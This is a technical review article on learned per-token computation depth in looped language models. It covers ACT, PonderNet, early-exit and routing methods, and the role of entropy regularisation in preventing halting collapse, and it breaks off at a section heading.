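# Learned computation depth in language models and the role of entropy regularisation

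## How a language model can use a different depth for each token

At each position in a text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text. Almost all language models send every token through the same number of layers. Looped language models run one group of layers repeatedly, and some learn during training when to stop, so the number of repetitions can differ between tokens. Ideally, an easy prediction takes one or two repetitions and a hard one takes the maximum, which reduces the average computation with little loss of accuracy. But this training often ends with nearly every prediction stopping at the same point, which researchers call collapse. A common remedy is to add a reward for entropy, a measure of spread, to the training objective.

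### Tokens, layers and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps two thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part lets each token take in information from the tokens before it, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer outputs a vector of the same length for each token, which the next layer takes as input. A token's vector at any point in the stack is its hidden state. After the last layer, a prediction head converts the final hidden state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary.

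Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers inside the layers, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The next-token loss measures how far this probability, p, falls short of 1. The loss is −ln p, so it is 0.69 when p is one half, 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, and 0 when p is 1. It is measured in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits.

Different models split text into tokens of different lengths, so their losses per token are hard to compare. Bits per byte (BPB) avoids this problem by dividing the total loss over a text, in bits, by the text's length in bytes. For example, a loss of 4 bits per token is 1 BPB if tokens average four bytes. Lower is better. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained looped models with between 140 million and 1.3 billion weights. The largest scored 0.24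 BPB lower than the smallest, while many of the differences between training methods were closer to 0.02 BPB.

An ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, applies each of its layers exactly once to each token, whether the next token is the second half of a familiar surname or the answer to a sum. Attention takes somewhat more computation late in a long text because there are more earlier tokens to read, but that increase depends on position, not on difficulty. The usual way to get more computation out of such a model is to have it write out intermediate steps as extra tokens. Looping instead adds computation within a single token by applying layers repeatedly.

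### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model called Huginn in three parts. A prelude of two layers runs once and turns the tokens x into an embedded input e. A core of four layers then runs r times. A coda of two layers, with the prediction head on top, runs once at the end. Writing P, R and C for the three parts:

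$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 = \text{random noise}, \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

Each run of the core is one iteration. It takes the previous iteration's state and the embedded input, and returns a new state of the same size. Every iteration uses the same weights, so extra depth needs no extra weights. Huginn stores eight layers, but at 32 iterations a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The memory for weights depends on the eight stored layers, while the compute per token depends on the 132 layers it passes through, so a looped model's weight count is a poor guide to how much compute it uses.

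The other common layout has no prelude or coda layers and repeats the whole stack. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this layout in Ouro, a family of models whose 24 or 48 layers run up to four times. The maximum number of iterations is the cap, written T. With one iteration, such a model is an ordinary transformer.

The two layouts also differ in how the text reaches the later iterations. Huginn receives the embedded input at every iteration, while Ouro receives it only at the start and then keeps information about the text only in its hidden states. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) calls the first design a re-read loop and the second a carry loop. Geiping and colleagues re-inject the input because they want the state to settle at a point that depends on the text and hardly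 at all on the random start. Ouro is trained to predict well within a fixed number of iterations, with no requirement that its state settle in this way.

Either way, a prediction can be read out after any iteration. In an ordinary transformer the state halfway up the stack has never been an input to the prediction head, so decoding it there is guesswork. In a looped model every iteration ends at the same place in the network, as Olszowiec and colleagues point out, and the same output layers can take over from there. The loss of token i then exists separately for each iteration t:

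$$\ell_i^{(t)} = -\ln p^{(t)}(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

A looped model can produce a prediction before its final iteration, but it has to be trained for that early prediction to be good. Zhu and colleagues attach the prediction head and compute a loss after every iteration. Geiping and colleagues draw the number of iterations at random for each training step, with a mean of about 32. Without some such preparation, early predictions can fail completely. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) ran Nanbeige-4.2-3B, a released model with two iterations, for only one, and its text degenerated and its scores fell to zero. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes the general problem as a mismatch between the computation a model performs in training and the computation it performs at inference.

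Looping alone does not vary the depth between tokens either. *LoopCD* (2026), a method for improving the output of looped models, runs every token for the same maximum number of loops by default. To vary the depth, a looped model needs another component that determines when to stop for each token.

Using a different depth for each token also complicates how transformers store information about earlier text. In every layer, each token's state yields two vectors, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer compares that token's state with the keys to determine how much each earlier token matters, then takes a weighted average of the values. During generation, software stores these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. An ordinary model stores one key and one value per token per layer. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each iteration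 because the state changes each time, so Ouro's four iterations need four times the cache memory. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) adds that the memory traffic from reading the cache also grows with its size. Early stopping leaves some cache entries missing. A token that stops after iteration 2 has no keys or values for iterations 3 and 4, and a later token that runs to iteration 4 needs them. Geiping and colleagues let the later token read the earlier token's deepest available entry, which works in principle because the same weights produced the entries at every iteration.

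### Two measures of spread, and two things to measure

Most models that learn where to stop have a halting head, a small layer that reads a token's state after each iteration and outputs the probability of stopping there. From these outputs comes the token's exit distribution: the probabilities, summing to one, that it stops at iteration 1, 2, and so on up to the cap. The entropy of a distribution p over T outcomes is

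$$H(p) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \ln p_t$$

with the convention that an outcome of probability zero adds nothing. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln T, when all outcomes are equally likely. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p lies from a second distribution π:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{\pi_t}$$

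The KL divergence between p and π is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes the result. In training, π is a depth prior, a fixed distribution over iterations that the objective pulls the exit distribution towards. The table gives both measures, in nats, for a token with a cap of four iterations. The "flat" prior gives each iteration one quarter, and the "early" prior is (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8).

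| Exit distribution | Mean iteration | Entropy | KL to flat | KL to early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2.5 | 1.386 | 0 | 0.173 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.6 | 0.940 | 0.446 | 0.099 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) | 3.4 | 0.940 | 0.446 | 0.931 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 1.386 | 2.079 |

The second and third rows have the same entropy, although one token is more likely to stop at once and the other is more likely to run to the cap. Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes, so rewarding it encourages spread without favouring early or late stopping. The divergence from the early prior does differ between these two rows. In every row, the entropy and the divergence from the flat prior add up to ln 4, or 1.386. Zhu and colleagues use this identity to show that rewarding entropy and penalising divergence from a flat prior are the same training objective up to a constant.

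In a looped model, "entropy" can refer to the entropy of the exit distribution or to that of the prediction head's distribution over the vocabulary, which measures how unsure the model is about the next token. With Ouro's vocabulary of 49,152 entries, next-token entropy can reach 10.8 nats, while the entropy of the exit distribution over four iterations is at most 1.386 nats. One can be high while the other is low. After "my sister's name is", many names are plausible, but a second iteration may not improve the prediction, so the exit distribution could put almost all its probability on iteration 1. When the model answers a multiplication problem, it can put nearly all the probability on one token even if the exit distribution was split almost evenly between iterations 2 and 3.

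The entropy term in Ouro's training, which Mishra and colleagues call "exit depth entropy", acts only on the exit distribution. Raising this entropy does not train the model to be less sure of its next word. Other work on looped models uses next-token entropy for separate purposes. *LoopRPT* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for Ouro-style models, uses a teacher model's next-token entropy to select hard tokens for training and treats the exit distribution separately. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tests next-token entropy as a stopping signal in trained models, so that a model stops once its prediction is confident enough.

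### Four meanings of "harder"

Whether depth follows difficulty depends on what counts as difficult, and the experiments on looped models use at least four definitions.

The clearest evidence comes from synthetic problems, where the experimenter knows how much work each one takes. Popescu and colleagues use a task called MANO, in which the model reads an arithmetic expression with its operators in front and must give the result modulo 23 straight away. For example, "+ × 5 7 4" means 5 × 7 + 4 = 39, so the answer is 16. Difficulty is the number of operations, up to ten, and the input contains no length marker that would reveal this number. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, use synthetic tasks because they see no way to measure the complexity of producing a token in natural language. A limitation is that modular arithmetic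 resembles very little of what people write.

A second definition, which works on any text, counts a token as hard if another iteration lowers its loss. Zhu and colleagues compute the drop in loss from one iteration to the next and count a rise as zero. Rises do occur, and *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies a related kind of model that fills in masked text, traces one token whose early prediction was right but drifted away as the iterations continued. This definition matters most for saving computation because it measures how much an extra iteration helps. A token can have a high loss without being hard in this sense. For example, a name that nothing earlier in the text hints at stays unpredictable however long the model runs. Wu and colleagues sorted tokens into fifths by their loss at a cap of eight iterations. In their 140-million-weight model, going from one iteration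 to eight lowered the loss by 0.34 nats in the middle fifth but only 0.12 in the highest-loss fifth.

One can also measure when the prediction stops changing, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Geiping and colleagues stop iterating on a token once the KL divergence between successive predictions falls below 0.0005. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that they posed as free-form chat, Huginn took on average 3.5 more iterations on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Olszowiec and colleagues record the first iteration after which the most probable token never changes again. This test is looser, because the probabilities can keep changing and the loss can keep falling while the most probable token stays the same.

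Finally, some studies use a benchmark's own difficulty labels. ARC, a set of school science questions, has an Easy and a Challenge part. Zhu and colleagues report that going from two iterations to four raised the smaller Ouro model's score by 6.1 points on Challenge and 3.7 on Easy, though the Easy score, already at 80, had less room to rise. Such labels apply to whole questions, and most of the tokens in a hard question are ordinary words. This may partly explain a result from Olszowiec and colleagues. Across their models, the number of times a token's top prediction changed differed by less than 0.08 between levels 1 to 5 of the MATH competition problems.

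These definitions can give different answers for the same token. Suppose a model is too small to solve a MANO expression with ten operations, so that after every iteration it gives each of the 23 possible answers a probability close to 1/23. By operation count, the answer token is as hard as the task allows, and a benchmark graded by length would label it hard. By loss removed, it is not hard at all, because the loss stays near ln 23, about 3.14 nats, and every iteration after the first is wasted. The two tests of settling also disagree. Successive predictions barely differ, so the KL rule could stop the token almost at once, but the leading answer is so narrowly ahead that it may change at every iteration up to the last. If further training lets the model solve the expression at iteration 3, that iteration lowers the loss by about three nats. A halting head should then no longer stop the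 token at iteration 1, even though the operation count is still ten.

Three questions therefore need separate answers for any looped model that learns its depth. Does training keep depths varied across tokens, or do they collapse to a single depth? If they vary, do they follow difficulty, and in which of these senses? Does stopping early save any computation? A model can vary its depth with difficulty and still save no computation. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) reports that Ouro's released code runs every iteration for every token and uses the exit distribution only to choose which iteration's output to use.

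## Learned halting rules and the losses that train them

Looped language models take their halting rules from Adaptive Computation Time (ACT, 2016) and PonderNet (2021). Both add a halting head and train it together with the rest of the network, without labels for how many iterations an input needs. ACT computes its loss on a single averaged prediction, while PonderNet uses the prediction after every iteration. Other methods, from 2019 to 2025, vary depth by checking the model's confidence or by sending a fixed share of tokens through extra layers.

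### Adaptive Computation Time (2016)

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a state from each element to the next. Such a network normally updates its state once per element. With ACT it can update the state several times before moving on. After update n, the halting head reads the state s and outputs

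$$h_n = \sigma(w^\top s_n + b)$$

where w and b are learned weights and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For each element, the procedure is:

1. Update the state and compute h.
2. Add h to a running total. If the total is still below the threshold q, go back to step 1. Graves used q = 0.99.
3. Otherwise stop. Call this update N, and replace its h by the remainder R, which is 1 minus the sum of all earlier h values. The N weights now sum to one.
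4. Average the N states and the N outputs using these weights. The averages are the network's state and prediction for this element.

Suppose the halting head outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The running total is 0.2, then 0.7, then 1.2, so the network stops after three updates, and the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The threshold is slightly below 1 because the logistic function never reaches 1, so with a threshold of exactly 1 every element would need at least two updates.

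If training only reduces prediction error, the network tends to run as long as it can. Graves therefore added a ponder cost with weight τ, summed over the elements of the sequence:

$$\hat{L} = L + \tau \sum (N + R)$$

The goal is to reduce N, but N is a whole number that small changes to the weights usually leave unchanged, so it gives gradient descent no signal. R does change smoothly. In the example, the ponder cost is 3.3. Raising the second output from 0.5 to 0.78 shrinks the remainder to 0.02 and the cost to 3.02. At 0.79, the total reaches 0.99 after only two updates, and the cost jumps down to 2.8. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots these jumps. Graves first described the cost as smooth, then corrected this after other researchers pointed out the jumps. Training does not account for them and pushes R down everywhere.

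A more obvious penalty would be the mean number of updates, with each h read as the probability of stopping at that update. When Graves tried this, networks learned to exploit it. For example, a network could output 0.98 at the first update, zero for the next eight, and a high value at the tenth. The mean is then about 1.2 updates, but the network runs all ten because the running total stays below 0.99 until the tenth. The tenth state has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, but the networks learned to make their late states large enough in magnitude to dominate it.

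ACT helped a great deal on synthetic tasks. In the parity task, the network receives 64 numbers at once and must report whether the number of ones among them is odd. Without ACT, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With τ at 0.03 or below, the mean error fell below 5%, and at intermediate penalties the number of updates grew roughly in line with the number of bits to count. In an addition task, the networks that used the fewest updates needed about one more for each extra digit. In a sorting task, ACT cut the error from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks needed roughly nine times the computation.

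When the network predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time, its error was about the same with and without ACT. The network used extra updates at spaces between words and even more at commas and full stops, but none in random ID numbers, where the loss is high and more computation cannot reduce it. So the number of updates tracked the loss that computation can remove more closely than the total loss.

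Graves named sensitivity to the time penalty τ as a weakness of the method. On a binary-logic task, high penalties reduced the number of updates to one, an early case of collapse in which the networks behaved exactly like networks without ACT. At low penalties, networks solved the parity task with widely varying numbers of updates.

### ACT in a looped transformer (2018)

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied ACT to a transformer that repeats one block. All positions in the text update in parallel, and each keeps its own running total. When a position's total passes the threshold, the model copies that position's state forward unchanged, and other positions can still attend to it. The loop ends when every position has stopped or when it reaches the cap.

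On bAbI, a set of short stories with questions about them, the average depth rose with the number of facts a question required: 2.3 steps for one fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. Depth varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 2.2 steps for three facts. Many positions in the longer stories used for three-fact questions stopped after one or two steps, presumably because they held facts irrelevant to the question.

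The test closest to language modelling was LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage using context from several earlier sentences. Dehghani and colleagues report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. The model with halting reached 142 on the test set and took 8.2 steps on average. Models with a fixed depth of six, eight and nine steps reached 319, 202 and 239. Extra steps alone therefore do not explain the gain, and the researchers suggest that halting may act as a regulariser, reducing overfitting. But on a control set of ordinary passages, all four models had perplexities between 129 and 131. Halting also did not save computation here, since the model ran more steps than the best fixed-depth model the paper had started with.

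In machine translation, halting slightly reduced quality, and the paper's best translation model didn't use it. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), later versions of the Universal Transformer often dropped ACT and kept only the repeated layers, but interest in learned halting returned in 2025 and 2026.

### PonderNet and the exit distribution (2021)

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the halting head but changed the meaning of its output. The output λ at iteration t is the probability of stopping there, given that the model has not stopped already. To stop at iteration t, the model must continue past every earlier iteration and then stop, so

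$$p_t = \lambda_t \prod_{j=1}^{t-1} (1 - \lambda_j) \quad \text{for } t < T, \qquad p_T = \prod_{j=1}^{T-1} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

The last iteration receives all the remaining probability, whatever the head outputs there, so the exit probabilities sum to one. If S is the probability of still running after iteration t, each exit probability before the cap is the drop in S at that iteration. These drops add up to 1 minus the value of S just before the cap, and the last iteration's exit probability equals that value of S.

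With a cap of four and stopping probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the calculation is:

| Iteration | Still running on arrival | Stopping probability | Exit probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | (forced) | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The mean is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 iterations. ACT turned the same three outputs into weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 because it treats each output as a share of the total weight rather than of the weight that remains.

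PonderNet's loss weights the prediction loss at each iteration by the probability of stopping there, and adds a penalty for straying from a prior:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \, \ell^{(t)} + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

The prior π is a geometric distribution cut off at the cap. Each iteration has 1 − λp times the probability of the one before, and without the cut-off the mean would be 1/λp. Banino and colleagues chose this prior to pull the mean depth towards that value and to keep some probability on every iteration; the next section examines these effects. Every part of this loss changes smoothly with the stopping probabilities, which is not true of ACT's ponder cost.

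The difference between ACT's averaged prediction and PonderNet's averaged loss matters for early stopping, because the averaged prediction can be good even when a model that stopped early would be confidently wrong. Suppose the correct answer to a question is yes, and the network outputs a score, where positive means yes and the loss is ln(1 + e^−score). If the score is −4 after one iteration and +8 after two, each with weight one half, the average score is +2 and an ACT-style loss is only 0.13. The separate losses are 4.02 and 0.0003, so PonderNet's weighted loss is 2.01. Wu and colleagues compare the two kinds of loss in language models, with results covered in a later section.

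In PonderNet's loss, the exit distribution also determines how much each iteration learns. An iteration with an exit probability of 0.01 contributes 1% of its prediction loss for that token, so training does little to improve its prediction. Popescu and colleagues argue that this double role makes failures hard to diagnose, because a poor result may come from the stopping rule or from the states it had to choose between. As a comparison, they train models with fixed loss weights,

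$$L_{\text{fixed}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t \, \ell^{(t)}$$

and add a stopping rule afterwards. The weights are the same for every token and can be equal or favour early iterations.

PonderNet's original experiments covered parity, bAbI and a task of linking images through shared associations. On parity, Banino and colleagues tried ten values of λp and twenty of ACT's τ. PonderNet failed only at λp = 0.9, where the prior's mean is about one iteration. At λp = 0.1, where the prior's mean is ten iterations, it settled at about three. ACT solved the task for only a few values of τ, and the results varied greatly between random starts.

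This is weaker evidence against ACT than it first appears. Every τ in that comparison was 0.02 or lower, a range in which Graves had reported mean errors below 5%. Among other differences from Graves's set-up, the comparison capped updates at 20 instead of 100 and used a learning rate three times as high, so ACT's success depends on more than τ. The evidence for PonderNet's robustness is also limited, because the parity experiments varied the prior but kept β, which sets how strongly the model is pulled towards it, at 0.01.

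PonderNet did clearly better than ACT on longer inputs. In a version of parity with 96 positions, the networks were trained on inputs with up to 48 nonzero elements and tested on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect, and its number of iterations rose from about three to five, while ACT did no better than chance. On bAbI, PonderNet and the Universal Transformer both solved all 20 tasks, but PonderNet took 1,658 steps and the Universal Transformer took 10,161.

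None of these tasks requires a separate depth for each generated token. Banino and colleagues recommend one depth for the whole input, and point out that a chain of PonderNet modules would need a loss for every combination of stopping points. Looped language models avoid this by running all tokens together during training. In the models of Wu and colleagues, for example, every token runs to the cap, so a token's loss at iteration 3 is computed with all earlier tokens also having run three iterations. During generation, some of those earlier tokens may have stopped sooner.

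### Turning the distribution into a stopping point

After training, PonderNet samples whether to stop at each iteration, with probability λ of stopping. In the worked example, one run in five would stop after the first iteration and one in five would reach the cap. The average over many runs would be 2.4 iterations, but the same input could get a different depth, and a different answer, on each run.

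Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *PALBERT*, measured the cost of this randomness in ALBERT, a text-classification model that applies one layer twelve times. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, sampling scored 50.8. Averaging the predictions of all twelve layers by their exit probabilities scored 55.9, but this saves nothing because every layer has to run. They replaced sampling with a fixed rule that stops at the first iteration where the running total of exit probabilities reaches q:

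$$N_q = \min \Big\{ t : \sum_{u=1}^{t} p_u \ge q \Big\}$$

This scored 55.7, nearly as good as the full average. ACT already used a running total, but here the rule applies to PonderNet's distribution, and q can change after training. The best overall value of q was 0.5. Higher values reduced accuracy and often made the model run all twelve layers. *Sparse Universal Transformer* (2023), a looped model with a similar exit distribution, set q to 0.999 and found that adjusting it after training could also save steps without reducing performance.

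In the worked example, the running total is 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With q = 0.5 the token stops at iteration 2, and with q = 0.9 it runs all four. The mean of the distribution is 2.4 in both cases. The rule stops at a percentile of the distribution set by q, so q = 0.5 gives the median. Balagansky and Gavrilov note that a model cannot stop at the mean or at the most probable iteration, because it would have to run every layer to find either one. It can compute the running total from just the stopping probabilities so far.

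The threshold rule halts a token at a percentile of its halting distribution, which can be far from the mean. A token runs to the cap whenever the last iteration holds more than 1 − q of its probability. Suppose the cap is eight, with 0.89 of the probability on iteration 1 and 0.11 on iteration 8. The mean is below 1.8, but at q = 0.9 the token runs all eight iterations. Wu and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a token with a mean of 3.7 and 18% of its probability on the eighth iteration also runs all eight. The halting head's expected iterations therefore measure depth when the model samples its halting step, but under a threshold one has to count the iterations the model actually runs.

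### Deciding before the loop or during it

ACT and PonderNet decide after every iteration whether to halt. A model can also choose a token's depth before the loop begins. Moosa and colleagues built both versions into the same looped model. In the early version, a small network reads the token's state after the prelude and assigns probabilities to all depths at once, and the model uses the most probable depth. The online version uses PonderNet's conditional probabilities and stops at the median depth.

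This method also trains the halting decision differently from both older methods. During training, the model draws one depth at random from the token's exit distribution, freezes the token's state at that depth, and scores only the prediction made from that state. A random draw has no gradient, so the method uses a straight-through estimator, which treats the draw as a smooth function when computing gradients. The loss therefore scores a single state per token, as early stopping requires, but training is noisier.

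In principle, online decisions are more flexible. Moosa and colleagues argue that an online model can copy any early policy, provided that its iterations can leave a state unchanged and its halting network is as expressive as the early one. An early model can't do the reverse, because it decides without the results of later iterations. A decision network large enough to do the loop's work itself could get around this, but would defeat the purpose; their decision network held about 8% of the model's weights. An early decision should therefore tend towards too many iterations, though they caution that the task and the course of training also matter. The practical advantage of deciding early is that the software has each token's depth before the loop starts.

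### Early exit from ordinary transformers (2019–2022)

Early exit also works without looping if a transformer can make predictions from its intermediate layers. In *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained translation models with an output layer on each of the six decoder blocks, which write the translation. They first trained all six outputs with equal weight, then added an exit predictor and trained it on computed labels. One kind of label marks the earliest block whose top prediction is correct, with an adjustable penalty for depth. The predictor learns an exit distribution from these labels, whereas PonderNet learns one from the prediction loss. Deciding after every block whether to exit gave a better balance of speed and quality than choosing the exit once, after the first block.

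On a small German–English dataset, the best predictor roughly matched a standard six-block model while using 1.42 blocks per token, 76% fewer. Much of this reduction came from good predictions at shallow blocks rather than from varying the depth by token, because the same model matched the standard one when every token stopped at block 3. The task also needed little depth. On validation data, a standard one-block model scored 34.2 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and a six-block model scored 35.9. On a much larger English–French dataset, the adaptive model still matched the six-block model while using 2.4 blocks per token.

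Elbayad and colleagues also tested a rule that needs no exit predictor and stops when the probability of the top word exceeds a threshold. Measured by blocks used, it did nearly as well as the learned predictor, but it has to score all 44,000 vocabulary entries after each block. When they counted this extra arithmetic, the learned predictor did better on the larger dataset.

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM), compared three stopping signals in a model with eight decoder layers: the gap between the two highest word probabilities, the similarity between successive states, and the output of a small classifier added after training. CALM sets the stopping threshold on sample inputs, using a statistical test to give 95% confidence that the finished text stays within a chosen distance of the full model's text, or loses no more than a chosen amount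 of quality. The threshold can loosen as the text grows, because an early mistake affects everything written after it.

The potential saving was large. A rule that had access to the full model's answer and stopped at the first layer that agreed with it needed an average of 1.53 of eight layers for news summaries. It scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, against 38.32 for the full model. The practical signals saved less. At a strict setting on the same task, the probability gap used 5.73 layers and more than doubled the total arithmetic. It still ran 1.41 times as fast as the full model because much of the added arithmetic can run in parallel with the next layer. State similarity saved nothing at this setting. At looser settings, CALM ran up to about three times as fast.

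These models also lack keys and values for the layers a token skipped. Schuster and colleagues copied the token's last state to each skipped layer, which then computed its own keys and values from it. This barely reduced quality. When they copied the already computed keys and values instead, ROUGE-L fell to 23.02. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights and needs keys and values produced by them. Looped models avoid this problem by sharing weights.

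### Routers with a fixed budget (2024–2025)

A router avoids the question of how much computation to use in total, because the designer sets that amount before training. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, applied this to ordinary transformers. At certain blocks, a router computes a score r for each token from its state. The k tokens with the highest scores go through the block, and the rest skip it:

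$$x_i' = \begin{cases} r_i \, f(x_i) + x_i & \text{if } r_i \text{ is among the top } k \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here f stands for the block's attention and feed-forward computation, in which the selected tokens attend only to one another. Multiplying the output of f by the score lets the prediction loss train the router. Because exactly k tokens go through the block, the hardware always handles arrays of the same size. A token that skips one block can still go through later ones, whereas a token that has halted in a looped model does no further computation.

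Top-k selection can't be used directly during generation, because it depends on the scores of future tokens. Suppose k is 1 and four tokens have scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. In training, the whole text is available, so the fourth token is selected and the second skips the block. In generation, the model has to process or skip the second token before the fourth exists, when the second has the highest score so far. Raposo and colleagues tested two remedies. One adds a loss that pushes the scores of selected tokens above 0.5 and the others below, so that a fixed cut-off can replace the ranking. This loss changed the main objective by 0.2–0.3%. The other trains a small separate network to predict whether a token would be in the top k, and does not affect the main objective. Its predictions quickly reached at least 97% accuracy, and using them for generation reduced quality only slightly.

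In the best version, every second block processed only 12.5% of tokens. For the same training compute, this version improved the training objective by up to 1.5% over an ordinary transformer. Another version matched the ordinary transformer's loss and ran each training step 66% faster because it needed less computation per pass. A version that scored tokens at random did much worse than both the ordinary transformer and the version with learned scores. In a preliminary analysis, tokens that went through more blocks tended to have less certain next-token predictions. But difficulty can't be the only factor in routing, because later tokens can't attend to a token in a block it skips, so routing also has to account for how useful the token is to them.

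In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied two forms of routing to looped models. In expert-choice routing, each iteration selects its top-k tokens from those selected at the previous iteration. With a maximum of three iterations, all tokens run the first, two thirds run the second and one third run the third. In token-choice routing, the router reads each token's state before the loop and assigns it a depth. This avoids looking at future tokens, but the router can assign most tokens the same depth, so it usually needs a balancing loss.

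Expert-choice routing therefore prevents collapse, because a third of the tokens stop at each depth during training, for an average of two iterations. However, an easy text and a hard text of equal length receive the same total computation, and the router only determines how it is divided. A halting head can in principle use less computation on the easy text, but its design does not prevent collapse.

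Bae and colleagues report that, for the same training compute and with fewer weights, their routed models had lower perplexity and better benchmark accuracy than both ordinary transformers and looped models of fixed depth. Their base models ranged from 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. Looping alone did not improve prediction. At equal compute, looped models with two and three iterations had losses of 2.81 and 2.85, against 2.78 for an ordinary transformer with at least about twice as many weights. However, routing uses less compute per training token, so a routed model is trained on more text for the same total compute. Some of its advantage may come from that extra text and not from giving the right tokens more depth.

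## Theory: what the entropy term rewards

Zhu and colleagues train Ouro's halting head together with the rest of the model. They use PonderNet's exit-weighted loss and add a reward for entropy. For token i, with exit distribution p and cap T, the objective is

$$L_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \, \ell_i^{(t)} - \beta H(p)$$

The sum is the expected loss if the model drew its stopping point at random from p. The entropy term lowers the objective when p is spread out, by β for each nat of entropy. Entropy is at most ln T, so with a cap of T = 4 and β = 0.1, the reward is at most 0.139 nats per token.

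### Collapse without the entropy term

With β at zero, the objective is just a weighted average of the losses at each iteration. This average is lowest when all the weight is on the iteration with the lowest loss, even if that loss is only 0.001 nats below the next lowest. If a token's loss keeps falling until the cap, the best exit distribution therefore puts all its probability on exiting at the cap.

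Gradient descent gets there through two effects. The first acts on the halting head's stopping probability λ at iteration t:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda_t} \sum_s p_s \, \ell^{(s)} = S_{t-1}\left(\ell^{(t)} - V_t\right)$$

Here S is the probability that the token is still running when it reaches iteration t, and V is the expected loss if it continues past t. Whenever continuing gives a lower expected loss than stopping, training lowers λ. The second effect, already noted for PonderNet, is that each iteration's prediction trains the layers in proportion to its exit probability. Zhu and colleagues describe how the two effects reinforce each other. Later iterations usually predict a little better, so they gain probability. They then receive more of the training signal, which lowers their losses further and moves still more probability towards them, until nearly all of it is on the last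 iteration.

The same feedback can also favour the first iteration. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, trained a 1.4-billion-weight looped model with Ouro's architecture and a cap of four iterations. When they skipped warm-up, the usual gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, the halting head often put almost all its probability on iteration 1 within a few hundred steps. Later iterations then received almost no training signal, and the model trained as an ordinary transformer. One possible reason is that a halting head that initially outputs 0.5 everywhere gives the exit distribution (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125), so iteration 1 begins with four times the training weight of iteration 4, when no iteration yet predicts well.

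This collapse is hard to detect from the loss. After 2,000 steps, the collapsed run had a loss of 2.38, and two runs that had escaped from the same state had losses of 2.36 and 2.39. Marchenko and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the exit distribution directly.

### The entropy term as a penalty

As explained in the first section, rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalising divergence from a uniform depth prior. Ouro's objective is therefore PonderNet's loss with π equal to 1/T at every iteration, apart from the constant β ln T, which does not affect training.

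PonderNet's loss has a statistical interpretation, which Balagansky and Gavrilov give for PALBERT and Zhu and colleagues give for Ouro. Suppose the stopping iteration t is a hidden variable that the model draws from the prior π before using iteration t's prediction. The model's probability for the correct token is then the average of the iterations' probabilities for it, weighted by π. With β = 1, PonderNet's loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of that average. Minimising such a bound is the standard method of variational inference, which fits models with hidden variables when the exact likelihood is hard to work with.

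The objective still differs from the likelihood of an averaged prediction. In practice β is usually well below 1, so the penalty has much less weight than in the standard bound. The objective also averages the losses, not the predictions, which is the difference between PonderNet and ACT described earlier. Because the logarithm is concave, this average is never smaller than the loss of the averaged prediction.

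### The best exit distribution for fixed losses

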